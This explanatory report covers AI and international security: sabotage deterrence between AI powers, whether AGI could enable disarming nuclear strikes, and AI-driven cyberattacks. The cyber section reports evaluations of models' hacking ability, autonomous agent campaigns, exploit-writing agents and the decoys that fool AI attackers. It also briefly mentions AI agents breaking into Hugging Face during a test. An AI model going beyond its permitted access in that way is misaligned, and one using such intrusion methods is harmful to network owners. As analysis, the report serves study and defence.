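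Opinions on the overall probability vary widely. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to act against a threatening project. Burdette, Mueller and two colleagues, who wrote *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in July 2025, are among the most sceptical. Mueller's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues argues that AI would cause more wars only if it gave leaders a new or stronger motive to use force and deterrence then failed. He writes that rivalry and hatred between states have always been common, yet wars between them are rare, above all in the past 80 years. Leaders tend to avoid wars that they know to be very risky, and the harm from a war between great powers is obvious.

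Desperate leaders may judge differently. Mueller gives the example of Japan in 1941, whose leaders began a disastrous war because they thought the alternative was worse. He finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the AGI race might feel much the same. He also assumes that wars do not start by accident, so his optimism does not cover the flash war that Brundage describes.

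### Strikes on nuclear programmes

The closest precedents are attacks on nuclear programmes. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and a reactor in Syria in 2007. The computer worm Stuxnet, which most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2010. In June 2025 the United States and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites. In other cases, governments considered an attack and held back. The United States, for example, studied ways to stop China's programme in the early 1960s but did not strike before China's first test in October 1964.

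None of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons, and each either had a far weaker military than the United States or had no ready means of retaliating on a similar scale. China in 1964 had no nuclear weapons either, but it was large enough to make a war very damaging to an attacker. The United States and China now both have nuclear arsenals, so an open strike on either one's data centres would carry a much higher risk than the raid on Osirak did. The precedents are less reassuring about sabotage, since Stuxnet did physical damage for months before Iran understood the cause, and it did not lead to war.

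The attacks also tended to delay programmes without ending them. Iraq expanded its secret nuclear work after losing Osirak and continued until the Gulf War of 1991. An AI project might recover faster, because its owner can copy software to another site, though large data centres and chip factories take years to replace.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists want to use the threat of sabotage to create stability. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They argue that a state will try to disable a rival's superintelligence project because its own survival is at stake whether or not the rival keeps control of the system. If the rival loses control, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it may dominate everyone else. Because each side expects the other to respond with sabotage, they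 argue, neither will make an open bid for dominance.

The attacks would escalate from spying and covert sabotage, such as tampering with a training run, to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, with physical attacks as a last resort. To keep this from leading to war, the three propose that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, build large data centres far from cities, and use AI-assisted inspections to show one another what they are doing. Alongside deterrence, they call for keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and competing for economic and military strength. They reject leaving developers alone and an unverifiable moratorium. They also reject an American monopoly project modelled on the Manhattan Project, because they expect rivals to notice and sabotage it.

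The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but the two work differently. In the nuclear case, a state retaliates after an attack, and each side is safe as long as its weapons can survive a first strike. MAIM requires a state to strike first, before the rival's project succeeds. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that this turns the logic of the Cold War upside down, because nuclear peace depended on the fact that neither side could gain by attacking first. Several other objections follow from this difference:

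- **The trigger is vague.** A nuclear explosion is an unmistakable event, as Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, stresses, whereas progress towards superintelligence has no comparable red line. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tests the proposal against established conditions for deterrence, including a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat, and finds that its current form fails them.
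- **The threat may be empty.** Mazarr doubts that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons.
- **The rival may finish first.** A state that reached superintelligence before the attack came might be able to prevent it. The threat then gives that state a reason to hurry.
- **Both sides would be on edge.** If each scrutinised the other for signs of a breakthrough, Mazarr expects frequent misperception and "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

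Hendrycks and Adam Khoja (2025) replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, maintaining that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into lasting dominance. They argue that capable states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it, so the practical task is to add measures that make those threats more stabilising. This is a good answer to the charge of instability if they are right about how states will behave, but it does less to show that the threats would work.

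The missing red line may be a smaller problem than the critics suggest. Mueller notes that an opponent can safely go right up to an exact line, while a vaguer threat may keep the opponent well away. But a vague threat also makes it harder for an innocent government to know what to avoid.

Mazarr's point about hundreds of targets applies mainly to physical attacks, since an intruder can spoil one important training run without destroying the whole industry. But this kind of sabotage depends on a delicate level of security, which *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes as strong enough to keep models away from terrorists and other non-state groups, yet weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage each other. When developers improve their defences against theft, they also weaken the deterrent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence over racing, partly because deterrence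 would slow both sides, but warns that it would become dangerously unstable if projects were so well protected that only a missile strike remained credible. Better security, which most governments want for other reasons, could therefore make MAIM depend on missile strikes, its most dangerous form.

### Root's game models

Philip Root's game models cast further doubt on the hope that states will only threaten sabotage. Root begins with a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, a game in which two players would both do better if they cooperated, but each has a reason not to. The United States and China each choose either to cooperate or to adopt a policy of sabotage. The payoffs in the table are invented to show the game's structure, and the American payoff is listed first.

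| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **United States cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States sabotages** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The United States and China each get one more point by choosing sabotage, whatever the other does. Both therefore choose it and receive 1, although both would have received 3 if neither had. Root similarly finds that mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium.

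He then adds repeated play, the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that follow from an AGI breakthrough. Each makes the competition fiercer and less stable. The effect of repeated play is unexpected because repetition often helps cooperation. With the numbers above, a state that sabotages gains one point now but loses two in every later round if the other side retaliates from then on. One possible explanation is that a lead in AI carries over from one round to the next, so a state that expects to pull permanently ahead has little reason to fear later punishment.

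In Root's model, dangers that both countries share can make cooperation possible. Suppose sabotage by either side leads to hasty, secretive development that lowers both countries' invented payoffs by two points. If both cooperate, they still receive 3 each. A country that sabotages a cooperative partner now receives only 2, so it has no reason to begin. But if it expects the other to sabotage, it receives −1 by doing the same and −2 by holding back. Mutual cooperation and mutual sabotage are therefore both stable, and each country's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

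In Root's model, each of the two countries acts as a single player with known payoffs. Real governments disagree internally, only partly control their companies and cannot be sure who sabotaged what. The models show which assumptions lead to conflict, but not how likely conflict is.

### Mueller's three strategies

A state can try to avoid an attack by changing any part of the rival's calculation. Mueller sorts the options into three strategies, which closely match the terms of the inequality.

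| Strategy | Intended effect | Typical measures | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect and pre-empt | An attack would reduce the state's chance of success by less | Air and cyber defences, concealment, hardened or duplicate facilities | High costs in advance, and the attacker can pick the weakest point |
| Threaten and respond | An attack would cost more | Retaliation, red lines, public commitments | Doubtful credibility against small or deniable attacks |
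| Reassure and reward | The rival would have less to fear if it did not attack | Technology exchange, transparency, joint development | Mistrust, and benefits that either side can withdraw |

Threats of retaliation are easiest for a state that already has strong armed forces, but threatening to respond in kind may not deter an attack. A country that is losing the race might willingly accept damage to its own AI sector if it could do similar damage to the leader's. The leader would then have to threaten something worse, which the rival may not believe. Threats also do little to deter an attacker who expects to remain anonymous. Nobody could bomb American data centres in secret, but the origin of a cyberattack or sabotage may stay unclear.

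The strategies can work against one another. A state cannot make its data centres as safe as possible and also leave them vulnerable to reassure its rival. Putting likely targets near civilians can make retaliation more believable, but Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend remote sites. The first strategy, though meant to prevent attacks, can even include attacking the rival's offensive capabilities before it uses them.

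Mueller considers resilience and the ability to identify attackers especially attractive, because they threaten nobody. He also advises the leading state not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its military power. The US government has limited influence over such claims, since companies that need investors have strong reasons to promise dramatic results. Finally, he recommends a dialogue with China, as neither country should assume that the present hostility will last.

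### Riding out the race

Frelinger and Mueller develop the defensive part of this approach in their AGI Rideout strategy of April 2026. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to cripple and to develop ways of countering a rival's AI-enabled weapons as they change. The first measure discourages the rival from attacking. The second also gives the United States less reason to attack out of fear of the rival's advances, because it could cope with them. The strategy is inspired by developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Frelinger and Mueller want to protect American progress from disruption and leave leaders with as many options as possible in a world with advanced AI.

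Mazarr proposes something similar under the name Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Washington would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, keep investing enough to avoid falling far behind, and prepare all of society for disruption, from power grids to disaster recovery. He admits there is too little trust for promises alone to solve the problem.

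Both strategies probably work best if AI advances gradually. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, so no single moment would give one side total superiority. If a system could instead improve itself quickly and turn the results into military power within months, hardened data centres would protect the leader while its rival grew more afraid. Mazarr believes neither government currently sees a decisive moment approaching, but he concedes that a single, profound threshold could change this.

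## Nuclear deterrence once AGI exists

Much of the fear that could drive a preventive attack is about what a rival could do once it has AGI. It might be able to destroy the other side's nuclear weapons before anyone could launch them, or shoot down any surviving missiles. If so, the worst danger between great powers begins when AGI arrives. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said on an 80,000 Hours podcast that the stakes of the whole AI competition depend on whether nuclear deterrence survives. If it does, even a state far ahead in AI will have to respect its nuclear-armed rivals, but if it fails, that state could threaten and dominate them as no country can today.

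### Why a second strike protects weak states

A state has a secure second strike if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. Large nuclear powers usually divide their weapons among underground silos, mobile launchers, bombers and submarines, so that an attacker would have to find and destroy very different targets at almost the same moment. Submarines on patrol are the hardest to find.

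James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, follows the strategist Thomas Schelling in arguing that nuclear weapons changed international politics because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, not because of their sheer power. His example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, 7% of America's and 2% of China's. Before 1945 such a country would have needed a great power as an ally to survive. Today its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and the United States, despite having thousands more warheads, has not been able to make it give up its programme.

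Fearon compares pre-nuclear conflict to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflict between nuclear-armed states to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weak state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a strong one. Rapid economic growth from AGI would therefore not allow its owner to conquer a nuclear-armed country. Rodriguez's guests on the same podcast gave a similar example: the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited leverage over Russia on issues that Russia cares enough about.

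### The case that AGI could disarm a rival

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two kinds of advantage AI might give a state. With "subnuclear dominance", the state could overpower its rivals without removing their nuclear deterrent, for example by crippling their infrastructure. With a "strategic monopoly", it could negate the deterrent as well. They suggest that AI might make the oceans transparent enough to reveal submarines, locate mobile launchers, or make missile defence good enough to stop retaliation. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner also expects superintelligence to undermine deterrence through better sensors, and Lawfare describes him as one of the few commentators to address the question explicitly.

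A more detailed scenario comes from Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, which considers what is technically feasible and leaves politics aside. It is set between 2032 and 2038, when either the United States or China has a clear lead in AI. The AI need not be superintelligent. It does most of the programming, design and integration work, which makes known but unaffordable military systems cheap enough to build in large numbers. The attack would then have four parts:

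1. The attacker strikes without warning in peacetime, when most of the victim's weapons are at known places: silos, ports, airfields and the garrisons of mobile launchers. Only a few submarines are at sea, and the attacker has to locate those.
2. Missiles from submarines near the coast, or from orbit, reach inland targets in under ten minutes. The victim's leaders need at least fifteen to assess the warning and order a launch.
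3. Cyberattacks, false alarms or the killing of leaders delay the order further.
4. Thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in space shoot down whatever the victim still manages to fire.

Pimpale estimates that a state with a large enough lead could build all this in two to five years. More precise missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which might reduce civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands and make leaders more willing to consider an attack.

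Even without AGI, a large nuclear arsenal may be vulnerable. According to Pimpale, a secret American study in 1983 found that, on generous assumptions, the new MX missile might have been able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos, and the US could track almost all Soviet missile submarines. But the United States did not attack, and an estimate that depends on generous assumptions is a poor basis for starting a nuclear war.

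### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose an attacker must destroy n targets, and each attempt independently succeeds with probability p. The chance of destroying all of them is pⁿ. For 100 targets, this chance depends on p as follows.

| Chance of destroying each target | Chance of destroying all 100 | Average number of survivors | Chance that no more than two survive |
|---|---|---|---|
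| 95% | 0.6% | 5 | 12% |
| 99% | 37% | 1 | 92% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.1 | over 99.9% |

An attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each of about 100 targets would still miss at least one more often than not. Even at 99.9%, at least one target would survive in about one case in ten. Small arsenals offer much less protection. With 20 targets, a 99% chance per target gives an 82% chance of destroying them all. North Korea, Fearon's example of a weak state that is safe, might therefore be among the first states that AGI could disarm.

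The last column matters if the attacker's leaders would accept some retaliation. Pimpale lists whether they would tolerate losing "a city or two" as one of the limiting factors. However, a surviving target may be a truck with one missile or a submarine with about 20, each able to carry several warheads, so the number of surviving targets can be a misleading measure of the damage they could still do.

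Missile defence considerably improves an attacker's odds of avoiding retaliation. If each survivor fires one missile and the defence stops nine out of ten, an attacker with 99% success against each target has a 90% chance of suffering no hit, the same as if it had no defence but 99.9% success against each target. But the chance of stopping every warhead falls as their number grows. If one surviving submarine releases 80 warheads and the defence stops each with 99% probability, the chance of stopping all of them is only 45%. Current systems fall far short of this. Pimpale puts the American stock at 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of a hit. By firing four at each incoming missile, the United States could raise the chance of stopping it to about 96%, but it would run out of interceptors after eleven missiles.

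Real failures are correlated, which can help or hurt the attacker. If an attack depends on a single piece of software that works perfectly 99% of the time and otherwise leaves the whole arsenal intact, each target still has a 99% chance of destruction, but the chance of destroying all 100 rises from 37% to 99%. A shared weakness can also add to the individual ones. If there is a 10% chance that the victim learns of the plan and launches first, the 90% in the last row of the table falls to 81%. The simple formula can therefore overestimate or underestimate the danger. It mainly shows how reliable each part of an attack has to be when the parts succeed or fail independently.

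### Fearon's reply

Fearon first argues that such an attack would be complex. The attacker would have to disable several submarines, mobile launchers, bombers that may be in the air and perhaps buried stocks of weapons, all at the same time. Even if AGI planned the operation brilliantly, thousands of sensors, missiles, communication links and people would still have to work as intended. Replacing the people with machines would add equipment that could also fail.

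The attacker also cannot rehearse a disarming strike, which happens only once. Air traffic control is complicated too, but its operators learn from millions of flights. To be 95% confident that a component works at least 99.9% of the time, engineers need about 3,000 successful trials in a row. They might manage this for a guidance system, but not for an attack on another country's entire arsenal. Testing components separately will not reveal a weakness that appears only when everything operates together against an enemy who reacts. AGI could run better simulations, but Fearon points out that nobody could easily tell whether their results were more accurate or badly misleading.

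Decoys make the task harder still. Suppose the attacker has 200 missiles to use against 100 launchers, and each missile has a 90% chance of destroying the launcher it targets. Firing two missiles at each launcher gives a 99% chance of destroying any one launcher and a 37% chance of destroying all 100. If the defender adds 100 decoys that look real, the attacker has only one missile for each target, and the chance of destroying every real launcher falls to about 1 in 38,000.

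Fearon also recommends randomisation. If a general picks a plan of attack by tossing a coin in private, no intelligence can know the choice before the order goes out. Randomisation can also hide a submarine's future course, but not its present position if a sensor has already found it.

Missile defence is also limited because missiles are only one way to deliver a nuclear bomb. A state that expected its missiles to fail could smuggle small devices into its rival's cities, much as criminals smuggle drugs, or place weapons on the seabed. In 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to attack airfields. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences. Fearon passes on a suggestion that, if submarines could be easily detected in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China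 could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

He recommends protecting command systems from attack by keeping them strictly separate from outside networks and using strong encryption together with printed tables of random codes. He adds that the effects of such attacks are usually temporary, so an attacker who disabled the command network would still need to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the other side restored the network.

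His last point is that new defences take time to deploy. Even an excellent interceptor provides no protection until factories have built it and soldiers have learned to use it. AGI could speed up the design, but an army still has to settle thousands of questions about production, money and organisation, over which people have conflicting interests. Meanwhile, the rival can prepare its response.

### What computers can and cannot find

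Finding every launcher would require sensor fusion, which combines data from satellites, radar, sonar and other sources into one picture. In his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, Edward Geist argues that better computers alone will not make this picture complete. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025), a review of the book, sets out Geist's two reasons.

Data can be false because a sensor is faulty or the enemy has fed it false signals. An analyst needs some theory of which data to ignore, and cannot derive that theory entirely from data that may themselves be wrong.

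The other reason is computational complexity, meaning how quickly the work grows as a problem gets larger. Suppose two sensors each detect 20 objects, and a computer must work out which detections are of the same object. There are more than two billion billion ways to pair them all. Efficient methods can find the best one without trying every possibility, but for three or more sensors nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Adding sensors therefore rules out some false pictures but makes the calculation harder, and the answer is useful only if it arrives before the launchers have moved.

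Geist takes this to mean that even AGI could not solve the sensor fusion problem well enough for a successful first strike. Lin, who admires the book, notes that the theory applies to the worst cases and real battlefields may be easier. He adds that computers can often find a nearly optimal answer with far less work. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern objects more broadly to arguments that complexity must keep AI weak, because they ignore extra resources and the large returns that a small advantage in intelligence can bring. These objections seem to show that complexity theory does not rule out a successful first strike. They are less convincing as a reason to expect one, because an attacker must find nearly every launcher and the defender will try to create the hard cases.

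Lin also describes an advantage for the defender that does not depend on complexity theory. The defender knows its own forces and can test decoys and jamming against a simulated attack, while the attacker has to guess which countermeasures it will meet. Geist expects AI to be most useful to the defender for this reason.

Geist and Alvin Moon looked for firmer limits in a 2025 RAND paper, *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*. Fearon cites it for constraints from computational complexity and the laws of physics. Such limits rule out some claims about omnipotent machines, but physics allows far more than intelligence services can do now, and Fearon accepts that his own bounds are not tight.

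### Where Fearon's case is weakest

Fearon calls one style of argument "AGI Calvinball", after the comic-strip game in which players invent the rules as they go. If people respond to every proposed defence by imagining a new power for the AGI, no policy can succeed and discussion becomes pointless. The complaint is fair, but it lets him set aside some abilities that a government should worry about. When he considers an AGI that brainwashes or blackmails the people who run a nuclear command system, he admits he does not know what anyone could do. His conclusion that deterrence will survive does not cover highly effective mind control.

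An attacker without mind control could still bribe a technician, forge an order or tamper with a supplier's parts, as spies did before AI. Stuxnet reached Natanz even though the plant's control network had no connection to the internet. Fearon says he would be surprised if there were no clever ways of protecting communications, but he does not demonstrate that there are any. However, corrupting one technician would not be enough, because an attacker would have to compromise several separate systems without being discovered and keep them all disabled long enough to destroy the weapons.

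A long one-sided lead is the more serious problem. Most of Fearon's remedies assume the threatened state has time, since decoys may take months to build and submarines many years. Pimpale concedes that preserving the ability to retaliate tends to be much easier than preventing retaliation, but argues that a state with stronger AI could answer each countermeasure faster than its rival could produce the next one. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), AI that speeds up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. If one side alone made most of that progress, past arms races would be a poor guide.

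Whether a lead in research would become a lead in weapons depends partly on industrial capacity. Aschenbrenner expects robots to build factories that build more robots. The reviewer in Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* objects that AGI alone is not enough, because somebody also has to mine and transport the materials. Pimpale acknowledges that physical testing also slows development. If a weapon takes ten years to develop and four of those are spent on experiments that cannot be sped up, the project would still take four years even with infinitely fast research.

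Pimpale estimates that America currently leads China in AI by about seven months. With that lead, China would have equally good AI long before a two-to-five-year programme was complete. The scenario therefore requires the lead to grow to years, perhaps because the better AI speeds up its own development or because governments stop researchers and secrets from moving between companies.

The plan also requires surprise, but the preparations could alert a rival. An attacker might disguise weapons in orbit as a data centre, as Pimpale suggests, but the rival would hardly ignore the launch of 100,000 satellites. It could send more submarines to sea and disperse its mobile launchers, leaving the attacker without the fixed targets that a peacetime strike depends on. The attacker could avoid the need for surprise by displaying its new strength and demanding surrender, but this would warn the rival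 and give it a strong reason to hide weapons.

A successful disarming strike on the United States, Russia or China therefore looks unlikely unless one side gets years ahead and the others fail to notice in time. Countries with small arsenals face a greater risk, and could face it sooner.

### The danger while states adjust

Fearon's defence of deterrence relies on states taking countermeasures. He accepts that these "may come along with dangers and heightened risks", and several could make a nuclear war more likely even if a disarming strike never becomes possible.

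A larger arsenal is the most obvious response. An attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each target has a 37% chance of destroying all 100 targets, but only a 5% chance of destroying all 300. However, a rival that sees 200 new weapons may add its own. Hiding weapons is another option, but a bomb in a foreign city could fall into the wrong hands, and its discovery could start a war. Fearon also mentions missiles programmed in advance that need no contact after launch. An enemy could not take control of these missiles, but the government that launched them could not call them back if it changed its mind.

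Faster launch procedures are probably the most dangerous response, because they shorten the time for catching an error. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system Oko falsely reported an American attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the alarm was false and reported a malfunction. A government that expected to lose its weapons within ten minutes would have less time to make such a judgement.

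Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 2% chance of a convincing false alarm each year. If leaders have time to check and would launch by mistake in one such case in a hundred, the annual risk of a mistaken launch is 0.02%. If a faster launch procedure raises that to one case in ten, the risk is 0.2%. The faster procedure then makes nuclear war less likely only if it lowers the annual chance of a disarming attack by more than 0.18 percentage points. A government that greatly overestimates its rival's AI could easily adopt the faster procedure even when it makes nuclear war more likely.

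In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) expects the least secure states to take the greatest risks, because states that doubt their second-strike capability may accept automation to respond in time, while those that trust it have little reason to let machines make dangerous nuclear decisions. He discusses AI built for particular tasks, not AGI, and stresses that there is hardly any evidence yet of how militaries will use it in nuclear systems.

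An older example is the Soviet system Perimeter. According to most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and send up rockets to transmit the order. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Perimeter illustrates what a government may build when it fears that a first strike will kill its leaders, although it did not use AI in the modern sense.

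Horowitz also gives a reason to think the danger changes over time. People often overestimate a new technology and stop looking for its mistakes. A warning system that officers trust too much is most likely to cause a disaster during this early period. Later, the technology may work better than people believe, and ideally their trust eventually matches its performance. Better AI could by then make false alarms rarer, although a new generation of systems might start the process again.

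*Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* likewise argues that AI could encourage arms races, riskier postures and very short response times without ending deterrence. These effects could begin before AGI, because states respond to what they think a rival may soon be able to do, and submarines take so long to build that a cautious government has to start early. Fearon thinks a leader is unlikely to coolly plan a first strike, and worries more about a severe crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. Faster launch procedures on both sides would make that fear more reasonable.

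If no state gets far ahead, the risk of nuclear war between great powers probably peaks during this adjustment, which could begin some years before AGI and last until governments have confidence in their new forces. If one state gains a long lead, the risk could peak after AGI, while the weaker side is still exposed. Horowitz suggests measures that would help in either case, such as agreements on human involvement in early warning and an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement" modelled on the Cold War rules for encounters at sea. Governments can negotiate these before they know which side will lead, and may find it much harder once one of them believes it has lost the ability to strike back after a nuclear attack.

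## Cyberattacks on existing software

People already use AI to break into computer networks, whereas a disarming nuclear strike planned by AGI remains hypothetical. Cyberattacks are therefore the best evidence that some security risks rise before transformative AI arrives. The risk of cyberattacks may also be among the first to fall afterwards, because software owners can use the same AI to find and fix flaws.

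Most large programs contain flaws that let outsiders do things the developer never intended. An exploit is code that takes advantage of such a flaw, and a patch is an update that fixes the flaw. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers use before there is a patch. Attackers often don't need zero-days, because many system owners install patches weeks after they are released.

A shortage of skilled labour has long limited attackers. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives the example of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, in which cyberattacks played a fairly modest part, though many experts had expected them to be decisive. Sophisticated operations take months of planning and thousands of hours of work, so they are hard to coordinate with an army's movements. AI that did most of this work would remove this limit for both states and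 criminals.

### Tests on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures a model's cyber ability by the length of the tasks it can reliably complete alone, based on how long a human expert would need. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 the estimated doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months. In a year, the length would multiply by about 2.8 at the first rate and 5.9 at the second. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, though AISI is unsure whether they mark the start of a faster trend.

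Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* explains that the February estimate required a model to succeed 80% of the time and limited how much text it could process. Attackers who can afford more computing power do not face that limit.

AISI also tests models on individual hacking problems. It reports that Mythos Preview solves 73% of the expert-level problems, and that no model could solve any of them before April 2025. Each problem tests only one skill, so AISI also built two simulated networks in which a model has to complete a whole attack, one of which requires 32 steps. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack on one network in six out of ten attempts and on the other in three out of ten.

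GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete a full attack of this kind, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI increasingly sees such abilities as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, developers will find it hard to improve a model's programming without also improving its ability to carry out cyberattacks.

The simulated networks are easier to attack than many real ones. The model starts with access to the network, nobody defends it, and setting off an alert has no consequences, as AISI acknowledges. The results are therefore most informative about organisations with weak defences.

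OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety rules. In the April 2025 version of those rules, one way to reach this level was to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The security company Irregular reported in its outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws across a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. The model scored 52% for evading detection, compared with 51% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular could test only some of the targets that exist, so its findings do not refute OpenAI's rating, but they suggest that good defences still matter.

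### Attacks in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign in which AI did most of the work. In May 2026 Google reported the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to create a working zero-day exploit. The criminals planned a mass attack, but their own errors probably interfered with it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that by September Google had traced a case in which a group of AI agents compromised thousands of login credentials in under six hours. Human attackers started all these operations, unlike the break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents in an OpenAI test.

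The best documented campaign exploited flaws in PaperCut, a program that organisations use to manage printing. GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks across the internet, reconstructed it almost minute by minute. PaperCut published a security warning on 27 August 2026. Four days later, an attacker who probably speaks Russian started with an empty workspace and broke into a real victim's system in Australia in just under four hours. The attacker gained full control of that victim's network about two hours later. The next morning, hundreds of AI agents started the main campaign and broke into at least 11 organisations in 26 seconds. GreyNoise eventually counted at least 440 compromised installations in 48 countries, belonging to 395 organisations that it identified and some that it could not.

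| How far the attacker got | Installations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Broke in | 440 | 100% |
| Stole login details | 280 | 64% |
| Stole deeper system or network secrets | 147 | 33% |
| Took full control of the network | 12 | 3% |

The later figures might have been higher if the attacker had followed up every break-in. When the attacker did gain full control, doing so took between 5 and 144 minutes. Almost half of the compromised installations belonged to educational institutions, probably because many of them use PaperCut.

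The attacker tried to spare 28 countries, including Russia and China, but 20 of the 440 installations were in those 28 countries. During an international crisis, a similar error could draw in a state the attacker wanted to leave alone. The agents ran on OpenAI's programming tool Codex but used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so restricting the strongest American models would not have stopped them.

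Google's quarterly reports suggest how quickly automation has advanced. In September 2026, its analysts had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets, according to *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026). Two months later, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) described one and said that agentic threat activity had crossed "a significant threshold". The system, called exploit_agent, was on a server that its operator had left exposed. It checked new patches for popular web software, worked out what they fixed, wrote exploits and launched them without human approval. The server also held data stolen from victims, and the operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

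Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World's Cyber Defense Window* cautions that Google did not show that every exploit worked or that every stage of each intrusion was autonomous. The methods were not new either. In Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, said that attackers are mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", only much faster and on a larger scale. AI is well suited to exploiting known flaws because there is a limited amount of material to study, whereas the search for a new flaw can go on indefinitely.

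Zero-day exploits have become more common. Google counted an average of eight a month in 2025 and about 11 a month in 2026 before August, when it counted 22, according to NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*. A single month is weak evidence of a trend, and investigators may also have become better at noticing these exploits.

### How AI attackers fail

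AI attackers are easier to deceive than people, at least for now. The security company Horizon3 tested 21 models and found that they fell for decoys, such as files with fake login details, 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for human hackers. Opening a decoy alerts the defender. If these rates applied independently to three decoys, an AI attacker would avoid all three 1% of the time and a human 25% of the time. The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*, which reports the study, also quotes Horizon3's chief executive as saying that a capable attacker may recognise the deception. Horizon3 sells security products, so it has an interest in the result. Developers or attackers could also train models to be more suspicious.

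A second company, Ensign InfoSecurity, had ten models attack a test system. All ten got in, which Ensign called trivial, but at least half struggled to consistently steal login details and move between systems. The PaperCut figures are similar, with many break-ins but few complete takeovers. In at least one case, an ordinary web firewall stopped the PaperCut attacker entirely.

Attackers also waste effort on code that does not work. After developers released patches for two serious flaws in the programming language PHP in October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits that failed when tested appeared online, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). These failures also made work for defenders, who had to check each one.

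Google's analysts find today's automated attacks easy to notice because the tools sacrifice stealth for speed, but they expect this to change. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports their forecast that sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks will emerge within three to six months, or by about May 2027. Irregular's evasion scores for two successive OpenAI models were nearly identical, which is weak evidence that stealth may improve more slowly than the ability to break in.

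### The time between a patch and its installation

Releasing a patch protects the customers who install it but exposes those who don't, because attackers can study the patch to learn about the flaw. Security therefore depends as much on customers installing patches before attackers exploit the flaws as on defenders finding the flaws first.

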